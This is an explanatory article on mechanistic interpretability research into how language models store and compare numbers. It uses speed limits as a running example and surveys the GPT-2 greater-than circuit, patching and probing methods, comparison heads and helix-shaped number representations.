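# How neural networks represent numeric thresholds such as speed limits

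## What a model must represent to tell that a speed limit is exceeded

A numeric threshold, such as a speed limit, separates permitted values from forbidden ones. Neural networks handle thresholds in driving software and in language models that answer questions about rules. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability (the study of the computations inside trained networks) have worked out in some detail how certain networks store and compare numbers. This raises the question of whether a researcher could find a feature inside a network that means "over the legal limit", which would be a measurable piece of internal activity that rises when a vehicle is speeding and not otherwise. Most of the evidence comes from language models given short prompts about plain numbers, years or prices, so applying it to speed limits requires inference.

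Take a driver doing 62 mph where the limit is 50. In Britain the *Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984* makes it an offence to drive "at a speed exceeding a limit", which amounts to an inequality:

v > L

Here v is the driver's speed and L is the limit in force. The inequality is strict, so a driver at exactly 50 mph in a 50 limit is not over. The margin is v − L, or 12 mph for a driver doing 62 in a 50 limit, and courts need its size as well as its sign. The Sentencing Council's *Speeding (Revised 2017)* (2017), the guideline for courts in England and Wales, puts that speed in the lowest penalty band, 51 to 65 mph.

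L depends on the road, the vehicle and the time. The UK government's guide *Speed limits* lists limits for cars of 60 mph on single carriageways and 70 mph on dual carriageways, where a central strip divides the traffic. Each limit is 10 mph lower for a car towing a caravan. A car travelling at 62 mph may therefore be 12 mph over the limit, 2 mph over or within it, depending on the road and whether the car is towing a caravan. The Office of Road Safety's *Rules for School Zones by State and Territory* (2025) lists a 40 km/h limit for most school zones in New South Wales, which applies only on school days, from 8:00 to 9:30 am and from 2:30 to 4:00 pm. The state's *Road Rules 2014*, as first published, also limited learner drivers to 90 km/h even where the sign showed a higher number. Under the same rules, a speed limit sign applies until the next sign with a different number, so the current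 limit may come from a sign the driver passed several minutes ago.

A network that separates speeding from lawful driving therefore needs five things:

1. The value v, as a magnitude (how large the number is) and not merely as the digits that write it.
2. The limit L for this vehicle, on this road, now.
3. A common unit. A driver doing 62 km/h under a 50 mph limit is well inside the law, because 50 mph is about 80 km/h, although 62 is the larger numeral.
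4. The comparison of v with L.
5. A link from the comparison to a rule. If 50 were a minimum speed, 62 > 50 would mean that the driver was complying.

A network could have some of these representations without the rest, which makes an over-the-limit feature harder to identify. Such a feature has to be active when the value exceeds the limit in force, whatever the two numbers are. A feature that responds to fast driving, to any number above 50, or to talk of police and fines doesn't meet this requirement, even though it will agree with v > L in many ordinary cases.

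### How a transformer processes one prompt

Most of the relevant experiments concern transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Suppose a user types "The limit is 50 mph. The driver is doing 62 mph. Is the driver over the limit? Answer yes or no:". Software first splits the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. Some models receive "62" as one token. Others, including the open model Qwen2.5, receive "6" and then "2". *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) studied number comparison in Qwen2.5.

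For each token position the network keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which every layer reads and adds to. This is the residual stream. In Alpaca, a language model of 2023 with 7 billion parameters, the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of one layer as two additions, here with the notation simplified:

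h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The vector at any depth is thus the token's starting vector plus everything that the layers have added so far.

Attn stands for the attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions to later ones. At a given position, a head computes a weight for each position up to that point, with the weights summing to one, and adds the weighted average of their contents. MLP stands for a layer of simple units, called neurons, that transforms the vector at each position using only that vector. In the original design, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise.

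Language models of this kind work from left to right, so the position of "50" never receives information about "62", which comes later. The network can first hold both numbers at the position of "62", after an attention head has copied the limit there. An MLP at that position can then compare them. Attention heads in later layers carry the result to the last position, where the network converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary and the scores into probabilities. If these steps work correctly, "yes" gets a high probability and "no" a low one.

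### How the vector might hold a magnitude

An over-the-limit neuron is easy to design by hand. Suppose the vector at the position of "62" contains the speed v along one direction (a line in the space of possible activations) and the limit L along another. A neuron with weight +1 on the speed's direction and −1 on the limit's would compute the margin over the limit, max(0, v − L), which is 12 for this driver and 0 for anyone at 50 or below.

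A trained network may not work as simply as the hand-built neuron. The arithmetic depends on how the network stores numbers, and there are four main candidates. If it stores them along a line, the vector moves in a single direction as the number grows, and the hand-built neuron works as described. If the line is logarithmic, equal ratios take up equal distances, so 50 and 62 are as far apart as 100 and 124, and subtraction gives the ratio of speed to limit instead of the difference. If the network stores digits separately, it represents 62 as a 6 and a 2 and has to compare tens before units. If it stores numbers on a helix, their size increases along the axis while their position around the axis repeats at fixed periods, such as every ten. A network may also combine these representations. Hindupur and colleagues found numbers on a curve in Qwen2.5 and, in the same activations, a straight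 direction that the model used to compare them.

### Tools for reading and changing activations

A linear probe is the simplest way to look for these representations. A researcher runs many prompts through the network, records the vector h at one position and layer, and fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b predicts the speed v, or so that its sign predicts whether v exceeds the limit L. If the probe is accurate on new prompts, a weighted sum can extract the information from h, but this doesn't show that the network uses it.

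If a researcher draws the speed and the limit at random from the same range, a probe that uses only the speed will still be right three times in four, because high speeds usually exceed a random limit and low ones usually do not. A fair test has to hold the speed fixed and vary the limit. The probe's training target also matters, because being able to decode the speed and the limit separately does not guarantee an accurate comparison. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that estimating two magnitudes separately and then comparing the estimates failed when the numbers were close, while a probe trained directly on the comparison generally did better in those cases.

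Activation patching tests whether a network uses a piece of information as well as whether the information is present. The researcher runs the network on a base prompt (62 in a 50 zone) and a source prompt (62 in a 70 zone), copies the activations at some position and layer from the source run into the base run, and lets the base run continue. If the answer flips from "yes" to "no", it depends on something in those activations. Patching the whole vector doesn't show what, because the vector may hold the limit, the result of the comparison and the wording of the sentence all at once. Results also vary with the choice of prompts and the measure of success, as *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cautions, citing earlier work by Zhang and Nanda.

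To patch one property and leave the others alone, a researcher has to know which part of the vector holds it. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, learns this from data. It multiplies the vector by a rotation matrix R, swaps a few of the rotated coordinates between source and base, and rotates back:

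h\* = R⁻¹[(1 − M) ∘ R h(base) + M ∘ R h(source)]

M is a mask of ones and zeros that marks the coordinates to swap, and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. The rotation matters because a property may be spread across several neurons. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a two-neuron network that computes a logical AND. Its weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of both. Swapping one neuron's value between two runs therefore gives a wrong answer. Rotating the values back by 20 degrees makes each coordinate correspond to one input, and every swap then gives the right answer.

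The search requires a hypothesis, such as that the network computes a yes-or-no variable, v > L, and answers from it. For example, the base might be 45 in a 50 zone and the source 30 in a 20 zone. Moving the source's variable into the base should then change the answer from "no" to "yes". If the swapped coordinates carried only the speed, the answer would stay "no", because 30 is under 50. Gradient descent adjusts R, with the network frozen, so that as many swaps as possible produce the predicted answer. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on new pairs that produce the predicted answer.

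*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied an extended version of the method to Alpaca, in what is probably the closest precedent for a speed limit. Alpaca had to say yes only if an item's price fell between two amounts stated in the prompt, and it answered correctly 85% of the time. A variable for "the price is above the lower bound" reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 0.90, and a pair of variables, one for each bound, reached 0.86. Two other hypotheses that would also solve the task, one based on the price's distance from the midpoint of the range and one that stores the range as a unit, peaked at 0.70 and 0.72. With random rotations in place of learned ones, scores fell to about 0.50 for the bound checks and 0.60 for the other two hypotheses. So Alpaca seems to check a number against a limit given in the prompt and pass on the result.

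High accuracy doesn't show whether the swapped coordinates represent "over the limit" or just the two numbers. In the example of 30 in a 20 zone, the answer would also become "yes" if the coordinates carried both numbers and a later layer compared them. Geiger and colleagues found this problem in a model trained to judge whether one sentence entails another. One subspace behaved exactly like the relation "this word entails that one", but a second rotation inside it isolated the identity of a single word with an accuracy of up to 0.98, so the apparent relation was a pair of stored words. In a small network trained to judge whether objects were equal, the same second step scored about 0.50, no better than chance, and there the network did represent the relation without its terms. Likewise, a stored pair such as (62, 50) is enough for a model to produce the right answer about a speed limit,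 but the pair doesn't itself represent that the speed is over the limit.

Distributed alignment search can thus confirm a hypothesis but not propose one, whereas sparse autoencoders need no hypothesis. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild the first network's activations as a sum of directions, called features, from a large learned set, under a penalty that keeps most of them at zero for any given input. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes three sparse autoencoders trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, some for things as specific as the Golden Gate Bridge, and fewer than 300 were active on an average token. A sparse autoencoder may find a feature that nobody thought to look for, but failing to find a particular feature does not show that the network lacks it.

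A feature can have a good label and still miss cases of the concept. Templeton and colleagues checked that the concept was present when a feature fired, and that changing the feature changed the model's behaviour. They had more trouble measuring whether the feature fires every time the concept is present. A legal threshold requires both, since a feature for exceeding the limit should fire at every speed above the limit and at no others. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which may not fire on "short" because a narrower feature covers that word. Similarly, an over-the-limit feature might not fire at 35 in a 30 zone because a narrower feature covers driving in towns. Barez and colleagues also note that autoencoders trained from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features.

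### Three standards for "locatable"

The claim that a researcher can locate the property v > L inside a network could mean three things, in increasing order of difficulty. The property is *readable* if a probe or a feature recovers it from the activations. It is *causal* if changing it changes the output as predicted. For example, switching it off while the model processes a speed of 62 in a 50 zone should make the model answer as if the driver were within the limit. The property is *general* if both results hold for new numbers, limits and wordings without refitting.

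Generality should be tested separately because a flexible search can find causal structure that isn't there. Wu and colleagues checked for this by running their method on a language model with random, untrained weights, which could not do the price task. The method found places where swaps gave the predicted output up to 69% of the time, about the same as always guessing the most common answer. That figure dropped to zero on every test with changed inputs or instructions.

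The results for the trained model generalized far better. A rotation fitted on a price range of 5.49 to 8.49 dollars worked just as well for 2.51 to 5.51 dollars, with an accuracy of 0.95. Accuracy was still 0.83 both when the researchers put irrelevant text before the instruction and when they asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". This is good evidence that the model checks a number against a stated bound. The evidence does not cover a limit that the model must work out from the road and the vehicle, or one in another unit, and the price bounds had no legal force.

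Failing to find a variable with distributed alignment search is weaker evidence than finding one. Wu and colleagues point out that the method can miss a variable that the network stores in a strongly non-linear way, and that it tests only the algorithms researchers have proposed.

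## The greater-than circuit in GPT-2

Much of the research on comparison inside language models goes back to one study of GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model OpenAI released in 2019. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave the model sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and traced how it predicted the next token. They counted any two-digit number above 32 as valid, because a war can't end before it begins. They were looking for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that can do the task without the rest of the model. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP, which is few enough that the researchers could test every component.

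The researchers filled the sentence with 120 nouns for things that last, such as wars, dynasties and pilgrimages, and with start years whose last two digits ran from 02 to 98. They left out years that GPT-2 reads as a single token, such as 1700, so that every start year consisted of a century token and a two-digit token. Call the two-digit part of the start year s, and let p(y) be the probability that the model gives to the two-digit token y. The main measure of success is the probability difference:

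probability difference = (sum of p(y) for all y > s) − (sum of p(y) for all y ≤ s)

The score is the total probability GPT-2 gives to valid years minus the total it gives to invalid ones, so it runs from −100% to 100%. GPT-2 averaged 81.7% over 10,000 prompts, which would result from, for example, 90% on valid years and 8.3% on invalid ones. A model could score well by always answering 99, so Hanna and colleagues also measured the jump in probability at the boundary, p(s + 1) − p(s − 1), where s is the start year. The jump averaged 6.0%, so the output does depend on the start year. Probabilities fell again 15 to 20 years after the start, probably because the model learned from its training text how long wars and dynasties tend to last.

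### Path patching

The components of a transformer feed into one another, which makes their effects hard to separate. If a researcher replaces the output of MLP 10 (the MLP in layer 10), the output of MLP 11 changes too, because MLP 11 takes its input from the same residual stream. Path patching separates these effects by changing a component's output along only one chosen route.

Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can swap one term in the sum that reaches a particular destination and leave that term alone everywhere else. The direct effect of MLP 10 on the answer, for example, takes four steps to measure:

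1. Run the model on the original sentence, with the start year 1732, and store every component's output.
2. Run it on the same sentence with 1701 in place of 1732, and store what MLP 10 outputs at the last position.
3. Recompute the answer to the original sentence with the "01" output of MLP 10 in the final sum, while MLP 11 still receives the original output.
4. Compare the probability difference with that of the untouched model.

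The year 01 makes a component's contribution easy to see. An MLP that normally raises the years after 32 will, on the 01 sentence, raise the years after 01, many of which are too early to be valid. The score falls further for components that matter more.

### The route from the start year to the answer

Hanna and colleagues patched all 144 heads and 12 MLPs in this way, one at a time, at the last position. MLPs 8 to 11 and head 1 of layer 9 had the largest direct effects on the answer. But an MLP at the last position has no direct access to the start year, which is several tokens earlier, so the researchers then patched the routes into these MLPs. MLP 9 depended on head 1 of layer 9, and MLP 8 on six heads in layers 5 to 8. At the last position, these heads attend to the two-digit part of the start year.

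The researchers used the logit lens to see which tokens' scores each component raises or lowers. This method multiplies a single component's output by the matrix that GPT-2 normally applies to its final vector to get the token scores. The heads give the highest score to the start year itself, such as "32" in a sentence with 1732. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the scores of years above the start year, while MLP 11 raises those of roughly the next 50 years. The logit lens skips a rescaling step that GPT-2 applies before the final multiplication, which could distort the results, but path patching gave essentially the same patterns.

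MLP 8 doesn't show the greater-than pattern and seems to prepare the input for the later MLPs. Performance dropped by 14% when the researchers patched its direct route to the answer, and by 39% when they patched its routes through the other MLPs. For MLP 10, the direct route mattered more, with a drop of 56% compared with 16% for the routes through other MLPs. So the heads pass the start year to the MLPs, which carry out the comparison in stages.

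To test the circuit as a whole, the researchers then gave it the original sentences and gave the rest of the model the 01 sentences. The probability difference was still 72.7%, about nine-tenths of the full model's score. When they swapped the inputs, it fell below zero, to −36.6%, presumably because a circuit that receives 01 raises the probability of years early in the century, which come before most of the true start years.

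These results show that the circuit produces most of the model's greater-than behaviour, but its boundaries are approximate. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) found in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* that it matched the model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model. But it failed three stricter tests: the circuit and the full model did not perform equally well, the rest of the model still held relevant information after the researchers disabled the circuit, and some of the circuit's connections were unnecessary. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections without making the circuit a worse match for the model.

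### How neurons add up to a cutoff

MLP 10 has 3,072 neurons, and patching most of them one by one made almost no difference. Hanna and colleagues looked closely at the few that mattered and found that none of them computed greater-than by itself. The reason lies in how a neuron affects the output. Its direct contribution to the score of year y, given the start year s, is a product:

contribution = a(s) × u(y)

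Here a(s) is the neuron's activation for start year s, and u(y) is a fixed profile, set by the neuron's output weights, of how much the neuron raises or lowers the logit of each end year y. The start year scales this profile but doesn't change its shape. A neuron whose profile raises every year from 33 onwards would be right for a war that began in 1732, but for a war that began in 1760 it would still wrongly raise 1733 to 1760.

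Several neurons with different profiles can together move the step. The fourth most important neuron in MLP 10 always raises the scores of late years. The third contributes nothing for start years from about 10 to 50 but has a distinct pattern for other start years. The tenth lowers the scores of all years when the start year is near the end of the century and few valid answers remain. Adding the contributions of the top ten neurons gives an imperfect greater-than operation, and adding those of the top 100 or 200 gives a sharper one.

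Learned features may be a better unit than individual neurons for describing this computation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) replaced MLP 10 with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input using a few active features. A handful of these features recovered most of the model's performance on the year task, while reaching the same level with neurons took many more of them. The most important features were each active for start years in a certain range, and they raised the model's scores for years after that range and lowered its scores for years before it. The transcoder didn't recover the model's full performance, so this is a simplified picture of MLP 10, but it suggests that the model handles the boundary with features that cover overlapping ranges, rather than with a single feature for "greater".

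### Ordered numbers without a proven role

An MLP could compute greater-than most efficiently if its input stored the start year as a magnitude. Hanna and colleagues found signs of this when they applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the input of MLP 8. When plotted along the top two directions, the start years lay in order along an arc. The outputs of the relevant heads showed the same order, but those of an irrelevant head did not. Much of the order was already present in the vectors that GPT-2 assigns to the year tokens before the first layer, although 02 to 09 formed a separate cluster there.

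The order matters less to the model than the plots suggest. Removing the directions the analysis had found barely changed the model's performance. The researchers also used a method called LEACE to erase from the heads' outputs all information about the start year that a linear probe could recover. This lowered the probability difference from 81.7% to 64.7%, so the erased information had some effect, but the model could still do most of the task. An orderly plot is therefore poor evidence that a network compares numbers by their position on it. The evidence is stronger for Qwen2.5, in which Hindupur and colleagues later found a direction that does affect the model's comparisons.

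Without causal evidence that the circuit uses the order of the numbers, it could be a lookup table in which the heads deliver the token "32" and the MLPs make a memorised set of larger numbers more likely. Hanna and colleagues consider this possible and place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and general arithmetic. The difference would matter for unusual speed limits, because a lookup table built from common limits such as 30 and 50 might fail for a temporary limit of 35, while a comparison of magnitudes should not.

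### Where the circuit transfers and where it misfires

To find out how general the circuit is, Hanna and colleagues tried about ten other kinds of prompt and checked whether GPT-2 still used it. The results show that the circuit responds more to the form of the text than to its meaning.

| Prompt, where YY is a two-digit number | Valid next number | What GPT-2 did |
|---|---|---|
| The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17 | Above YY | Correct, with the same circuit |
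| The price of that watch ranges from $ 17YY to $ 17 | Above YY | Correct, with the same circuit |
| 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17 | Above YY | Correct, with the circuit and a few extra components |
| The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17 | Below YY | Wrong: predicted numbers above YY, with the same circuit |
| The war lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7 | Below YY | Wrong: predicted numbers above YY, with the same circuit |
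| 17YY is smaller than 17 | Above YY | Wrong: always repeated YY, with other components |

The circuit also transfers to prices, so it doesn't depend on the subject being years. With everything outside the original circuit disabled, GPT-2 kept 88.9% of its performance on the price prompts, although those prompts still used four-digit numbers starting with 17. On the rising sequence it kept only 67.8%, which rose to 90.3% when the researchers added MLP 7 and two more heads to the circuit.

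GPT-2's failures are more informative about rules. On "ended in ... started in" and on BC dates, the correct answer is a smaller number, but GPT-2 used the same circuit and gave larger ones. Patching the circuit's components with 01 inputs improved its answers. On "17YY is smaller than 17", the circuit would have given the right answer, but the model didn't use it. GPT-2 also tended to continue short random sequences of years with a larger number, again through this circuit, although any number would have been valid. This tendency faded in longer sequences, and by 20 items the model chose larger and smaller numbers equally often.

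GPT-2 therefore has a mechanism that raises the probability of larger numbers but no reliable way to identify when a larger number is correct. A model with the same weakness might compare a speed with a limit correctly and still treat a minimum speed as a maximum.

### A set of allowed numbers in place of a flag

In the inequality v > L, the start year corresponds to L. The prompt does not include v, but every two-digit token is a possible v, and the circuit raises the score of each one that exceeds L. The scores therefore step up just above L, and the model never has to test whether one particular value exceeds it.

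The circuit has no over-the-limit feature, because the prompt contains no value that could exceed L. Its features depend only on L, so the closest equivalent for traffic would be a feature that is active when the limit is between 30 and 40. A model with such a circuit could probably continue "The limit is 50, and the police fined the driver for doing" with a number above 50. To answer whether a driver doing 62 is over the limit, it would also have to compare the limit with that specific speed and turn the result into "yes" or "no".

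### The same task in other models

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, so later researchers have looked for the circuit in other models. The most similar is DistilGPT-2, a six-layer model trained to imitate GPT-2. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) found that DistilGPT-2 put 75.0% of its probability on valid years, against 85.5% for GPT-2, even though it lacks layers 6 to 11. Head 1 of layer 4 did the job that head 1 of layer 9 does in GPT-2, and their attention patterns had a correlation of 0.945. Faumi and Sumanathilaka call this a comparison head, although in Hanna and colleagues' account such heads pass on the start year and the MLPs do the comparing.

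In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked the Pythia models during training. These models differ in size and were trained independently on the same text. Whatever the model's size, the ability to complete year spans appeared soon after about 2 billion tokens of training, at about the same time as two kinds of attention head that support it. Induction heads continue patterns that occurred earlier in the text, and successor heads make the next item in a series more likely, such as 12 after 11. Tigges and colleagues concluded that findings from small models often carry over to larger ones, although they checked this most closely on a different task, which involved names.

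Heads that attend strongly to the start year matter much more in some models than in others. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) ran the year task on three models that each use about a billion parameters per token: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. All three gave a valid year as their most likely answer 99.6% of the time. In each model, Xu picked the five heads that attended most strongly from the last position to the start year and replaced their outputs with an average. Accuracy fell by 69 percentage points in Pythia 1B, by 5 in OLMoE and by less than 1 in OLMo 1B. In OLMo 1B, the replacement shrank the gap between the scores for valid and invalid years from 5.0 to about 3.0, but other components kept the valid years ahead.

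The two studies are compatible, since Tigges and colleagues compared models from one family and Xu compared models from several. Together they suggest that the circuit in one model is a fair guide to larger or smaller models in the same family but a poor guide to models from other developers. Someone looking for a speed-limit feature in a new model would probably have to start over.

### Comparison with a yes-or-no answer

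Comparing two numbers that are both in the prompt is much closer to the speed-limit question. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) tested six models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on questions of the form "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". Four were Alibaba's Qwen models, and the others were Meta's Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B. All six ranked the right answer above the wrong one at least 98% of the time.

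For each pair of numbers, the researchers wrote one question with the answer "Yes" and swapped the numbers to get one with the answer "No". They then patched activations from the "Yes" question into the "No" question and measured how far the model's output moved towards "Yes", from 0 for no effect to 1 for a complete change. In Qwen2.5-3B, heads 5 and 7 in layer 24 of 36 had the largest effects, scoring 0.37 and 0.20. The next highest head scored 0.07. The same two heads also ranked highest when the numbers had two or eight digits.

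The outputs of these heads formed separate groups for "Yes" and "No" cases when plotted on their top two principal components. The residual stream showed the same separation entering layer 25, but not entering layer 24. To test whether this signal affects the answer, Bhardia and colleagues added a multiple of the first component to a head's output. The model's preference between "Yes" and "No" shifted roughly in proportion to the amount they added, and the answer often flipped. Qwen2.5-3B therefore has a compact internal signal that tracks the outcome of a comparison between two given numbers, which the GPT-2 circuit lacks.

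The other Qwen models had a similar arrangement, with one or two important heads in a middle or late layer. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 did not. In Llama 3 the "Yes" and "No" cases were already separate on entry to layer 13, two layers before the head with the largest patching effect. In Gemma 2 they began to separate around layer 18, seven layers before the corresponding head. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the most important heads in these two models amplify an existing signal, and that many components share the comparison. The early separation is better evidence for this than the patching scores, which alone would not support it for Llama 3. Its best head scored 0.23 and its next best 0.09, a sharper contrast than the 0.22 and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-7B.

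The plots are also inconclusive for the Qwen models. The residual stream can contain a signal that doesn't appear in the two directions of greatest variation, so a linear probe might have found it before layer 24. Attention heads mainly move information between positions, so the two heads may be copying the result of a comparison that the model made earlier, at the second number. Because the numbers were random, most pairs differed in their first digit, and patching at the first digits had a clear effect in every model. Speeding cases often depend on a later digit, as with 52 in a 50 zone.

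Every question used the sign ">", so "the first number is greater" and "the answer is Yes" were true in exactly the same cases. The signal in layer 24 could represent either, which is the most important limitation for an over-the-limit feature. Questions with "<" would distinguish the two. Changing "Is 1987 > 1923?" to "Is 1987 < 1923?" should reverse the signal if it represents "Yes" but leave it unchanged if it represents "greater".

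## Numbers encoded as a helix

Hanna and colleagues found start years in order inside GPT-2 but could not show that the model relied on that order. The evidence for addition is stronger. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) used a single formula to describe how three language models store numbers, and they call the shape it describes a helix. They then replaced the stored numbers with the formula's output and checked whether the models still added correctly.

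The three models were GPT-J (an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters), Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each attempted all 10,000 problems of the form a + b with a and b from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. Each number in this range is a single token in all three models. Most of the detailed results concern GPT-J, whose MLPs are simpler than Llama's.

### A line and four circles

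Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on the whole numbers from 0 to 360 and recorded the residual stream vectors after the first layer. For numbers up to 99, a vector's position along the direction of greatest variation changed almost linearly with the size of the number. Fourier analysis, which splits a pattern into waves of different lengths, also showed that the vectors contained strong waves repeating every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. This makes sense for decimal numbers, which alternate between even and odd and whose last digit repeats every ten.

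The formula combines both patterns. If h(a) is the vector for the number a, then

h(a) ≈ C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for each of T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

B(a) has nine entries: the number itself, and a cosine and a sine for each period T. The researchers used linear regression to find the matrix C, which gives each entry its own direction in the residual stream. They included the period of 100 because its wave was also large and it suits a base-10 number system.

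Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, like a clock hand that goes round once every T numbers. On the circle with period 10, 62 is a fifth of the way round, at the same point as 12 and 52. On the circle with period 100, it is 62% of the way round, at a point no other two-digit number shares. The linear entry supplies the axis of the helix, which all four circles share.

### Testing the formula by patching

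To check that GPT-J uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on pairs of problems such as 62 + 7 and 35 + 7. In the second problem, they replaced the vector for 35 with the formula's vector for 62 and measured how much the score of the answer 69 rose. They did the same with GPT-J's own vector for 62 and with three other approximations: the circles without the linear entry, the top nine principal components, and a polynomial with nine terms. They repeated the test on five other tasks. The table gives the average rise in the score of the right answer, at the layer where the rise was largest.

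| Task | Actual vector | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

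For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the actual vector, compared with 37% for the polynomial, a smooth curve with no repeating part. The circles alone reached 82%, so GPT-J seems to add mainly with the periodic entries. When the researchers shuffled the numbers before fitting the formula, patching had no useful effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit anything. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers also worked on the remaining 20%. Removing the helix's directions from the residual stream damaged addition about as much as removing the whole vector.

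The helix is an incomplete description, because the principal components did better on three of the six tasks. Its success on a − 23 gives some reason to think the helix could apply to speed limits, since the margin between a speed and the limit is also a difference. But none of the tasks was a comparison, and the polynomial did as well as the helix on rounded division, which depends more on rough size.

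### The Clock algorithm

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, a method earlier researchers had found in one-layer transformers trained to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. To add 36 and 28 on the circle with period 10, a model would start six tenths of the way round and move another eight tenths. It would end four tenths of the way round, which gives the last digit of 64. On the circle with period 100, the same procedure would end 64 hundredths of the way round. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that one circle is not precise enough in the one-layer case, because if the answer is 13, then 12 and 14 also get high scores. The network therefore combines several circles that turn at different speeds.

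In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the Clock algorithm has four steps:

1. The model stores a and b as helices at their own token positions.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. MLPs 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for a + b.
4. MLPs 19 to 27 and a few attention heads read this helix and raise the score of the matching answer.

Patching results support this division of labour. Twenty of the 448 attention heads accounted for 84% of their combined effect. Eleven of these twenty mainly carried the helices for a and b, five wrote the sum to the output, and four did some of both. At some layers, a nine-entry helix for a + b reproduced the effect of the last position's vector better than 27 principal components did.

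The third step is the least certain. Rotation requires multiplying sines and cosines, as in the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where GPT-J computes these products. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B, which may partly use another method.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, have since studied this step in Llama 3.1 8B. They found that 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2% of the total, account for most of that layer's contribution to addition. Switching them off cut accuracy from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the MLP cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computes the sum's position on a circle with that period. Llama's neurons multiply two weighted sums of their input, so they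 could supply the products that rotation requires.

The model uses these neurons for more than written sums. When asked for the month six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues patched activations from 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". This makes it more plausible that a model would store a speed the same way as any other number, although the researchers did not test speeds.

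### Why a line is not enough for addition

Adding numbers as positions on a line would be simpler, but the positions have to be extremely precise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors that explained 99.7% of their variation along it, then added numbers by adding their positions. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. On a circle with period 10, neighbouring numbers are a tenth of a turn apart, so small errors matter less.

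But short periods aren't enough to distinguish 64 from 74. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, had found that long and short periods have different roles in a version of GPT-2 XL that they trained further on addition. For 15 + 93, the long periods raised the scores of all numbers near 108, and the short ones picked out those with the right remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10. GPT-J's mistakes fit this account. Of its wrong numeric answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. These answers have the right last digit, so they match the correct answer on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10.

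### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, argue that language models represent numbers as sets of digits. They trained probes on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to place each digit of a number on its own circle, with ten positions for 0 to 9. On new numbers below 2,000, the probes recovered every digit 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral. When they wrote the numbers in other bases, accuracy was mostly below 20%, except for base 5. A probe that placed the whole number on one large circle was right less than 1% of the time.

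Changing a digit's position on its circle also changed Llama's output. Given "375 + 0 =", the model normally answers 375. Moving the tens digit to the opposite side of its circle should turn 7 into 2 and the answer into 325. Such changes gave the exact intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and a number close to it in about half. A similar test with a linear probe gave the intended number less than 1% of the time. Because changing the circles rarely gave the exact number, the model may also represent the same number in other ways.

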